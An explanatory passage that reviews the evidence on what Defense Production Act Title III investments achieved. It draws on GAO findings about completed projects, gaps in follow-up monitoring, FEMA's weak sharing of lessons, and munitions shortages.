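Neither side has good evidence about what Title III has achieved overall. The Hudson Institute, which wants the government to keep the act and use it better, found no comprehensive study of its effects on the defense industry. Eric Chewning, a former Pentagon official who oversaw work under the act, asked, "Are we actually expanding the defense industrial base, or just plugging holes?"

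GAO has the best record, though it is partial. Agencies made 222 Title III investments from fiscal years 2018 through 2024. By November 2024, companies had completed 85 of them, another 130 were under way, and seven had been canceled or had an undisclosed status. The Defense Department gave GAO results for 74 of the completed projects, one-third of all the investments. Those results reflect the department's needs when it made the awards, and GAO warns that the capacity may not have lasted.

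Projects under the act can turn out very differently. A company that made a key part for a military aircraft told GAO that demand had risen by more than 40 percent since 2019. A company that had received money for test swabs, probably Puritan, closed one of its sites in late 2023 because demand had fallen sharply. The swab money may still have been worthwhile, since the country badly needed tests in 2020 and 2021, but it did much less to prepare for another pandemic, because a closed factory cannot quickly start making swabs again. If the government wants spare capacity between crises, it has to keep paying for it, through regular purchases or a contract to keep equipment ready.

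The department often could not see such changes. It followed some projects for up to five years after they ended, including at least 18 completed ones awarded since 2018, but had no consistent information after that. GAO had also recommended that the agency helping to manage the act's loan program evaluate whether the program worked, and that recommendation was still open in 2025, according to GAO testimony. The $410 million loan made in 2023 runs for 20 years.

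Agencies also learned little from one another. The Pentagon has managed Title III projects for more than 30 years and has found, for example, that projects can go better when companies contribute their own money. FEMA, as coordinator, had not collected or shared such lessons. GAO read the notes of the 2024 interagency meetings and found no record of FEMA gathering lessons, although HHS was making its first awards that year. FEMA agreed to fix this and planned a working group on Title III, with the work due by the end of May 2026.

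The record on voluntary agreements is not encouraging for the munitions plan of June 2026. FEMA officials and industry representatives told GAO that the pandemic agreement came too late to have a meaningful effect and duplicated other work. FEMA blamed part of the delay on waiting periods in the act and asked Congress to relax them for emergencies.

Title III's results for munitions are also hard to judge. The Defense Department invested $247 million in missiles and munitions under the act from 2018 to 2024. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) still listed solid rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems among the parts in shortest supply. These shortages do not prove that the earlier projects failed, because wars in Ukraine and Iran raised demand far beyond what officials had planned for, and supplies might have been worse without the projects.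 To find out, the government would need to know how much each factory could make before the award and several years later, and what the company would have built with its own money.
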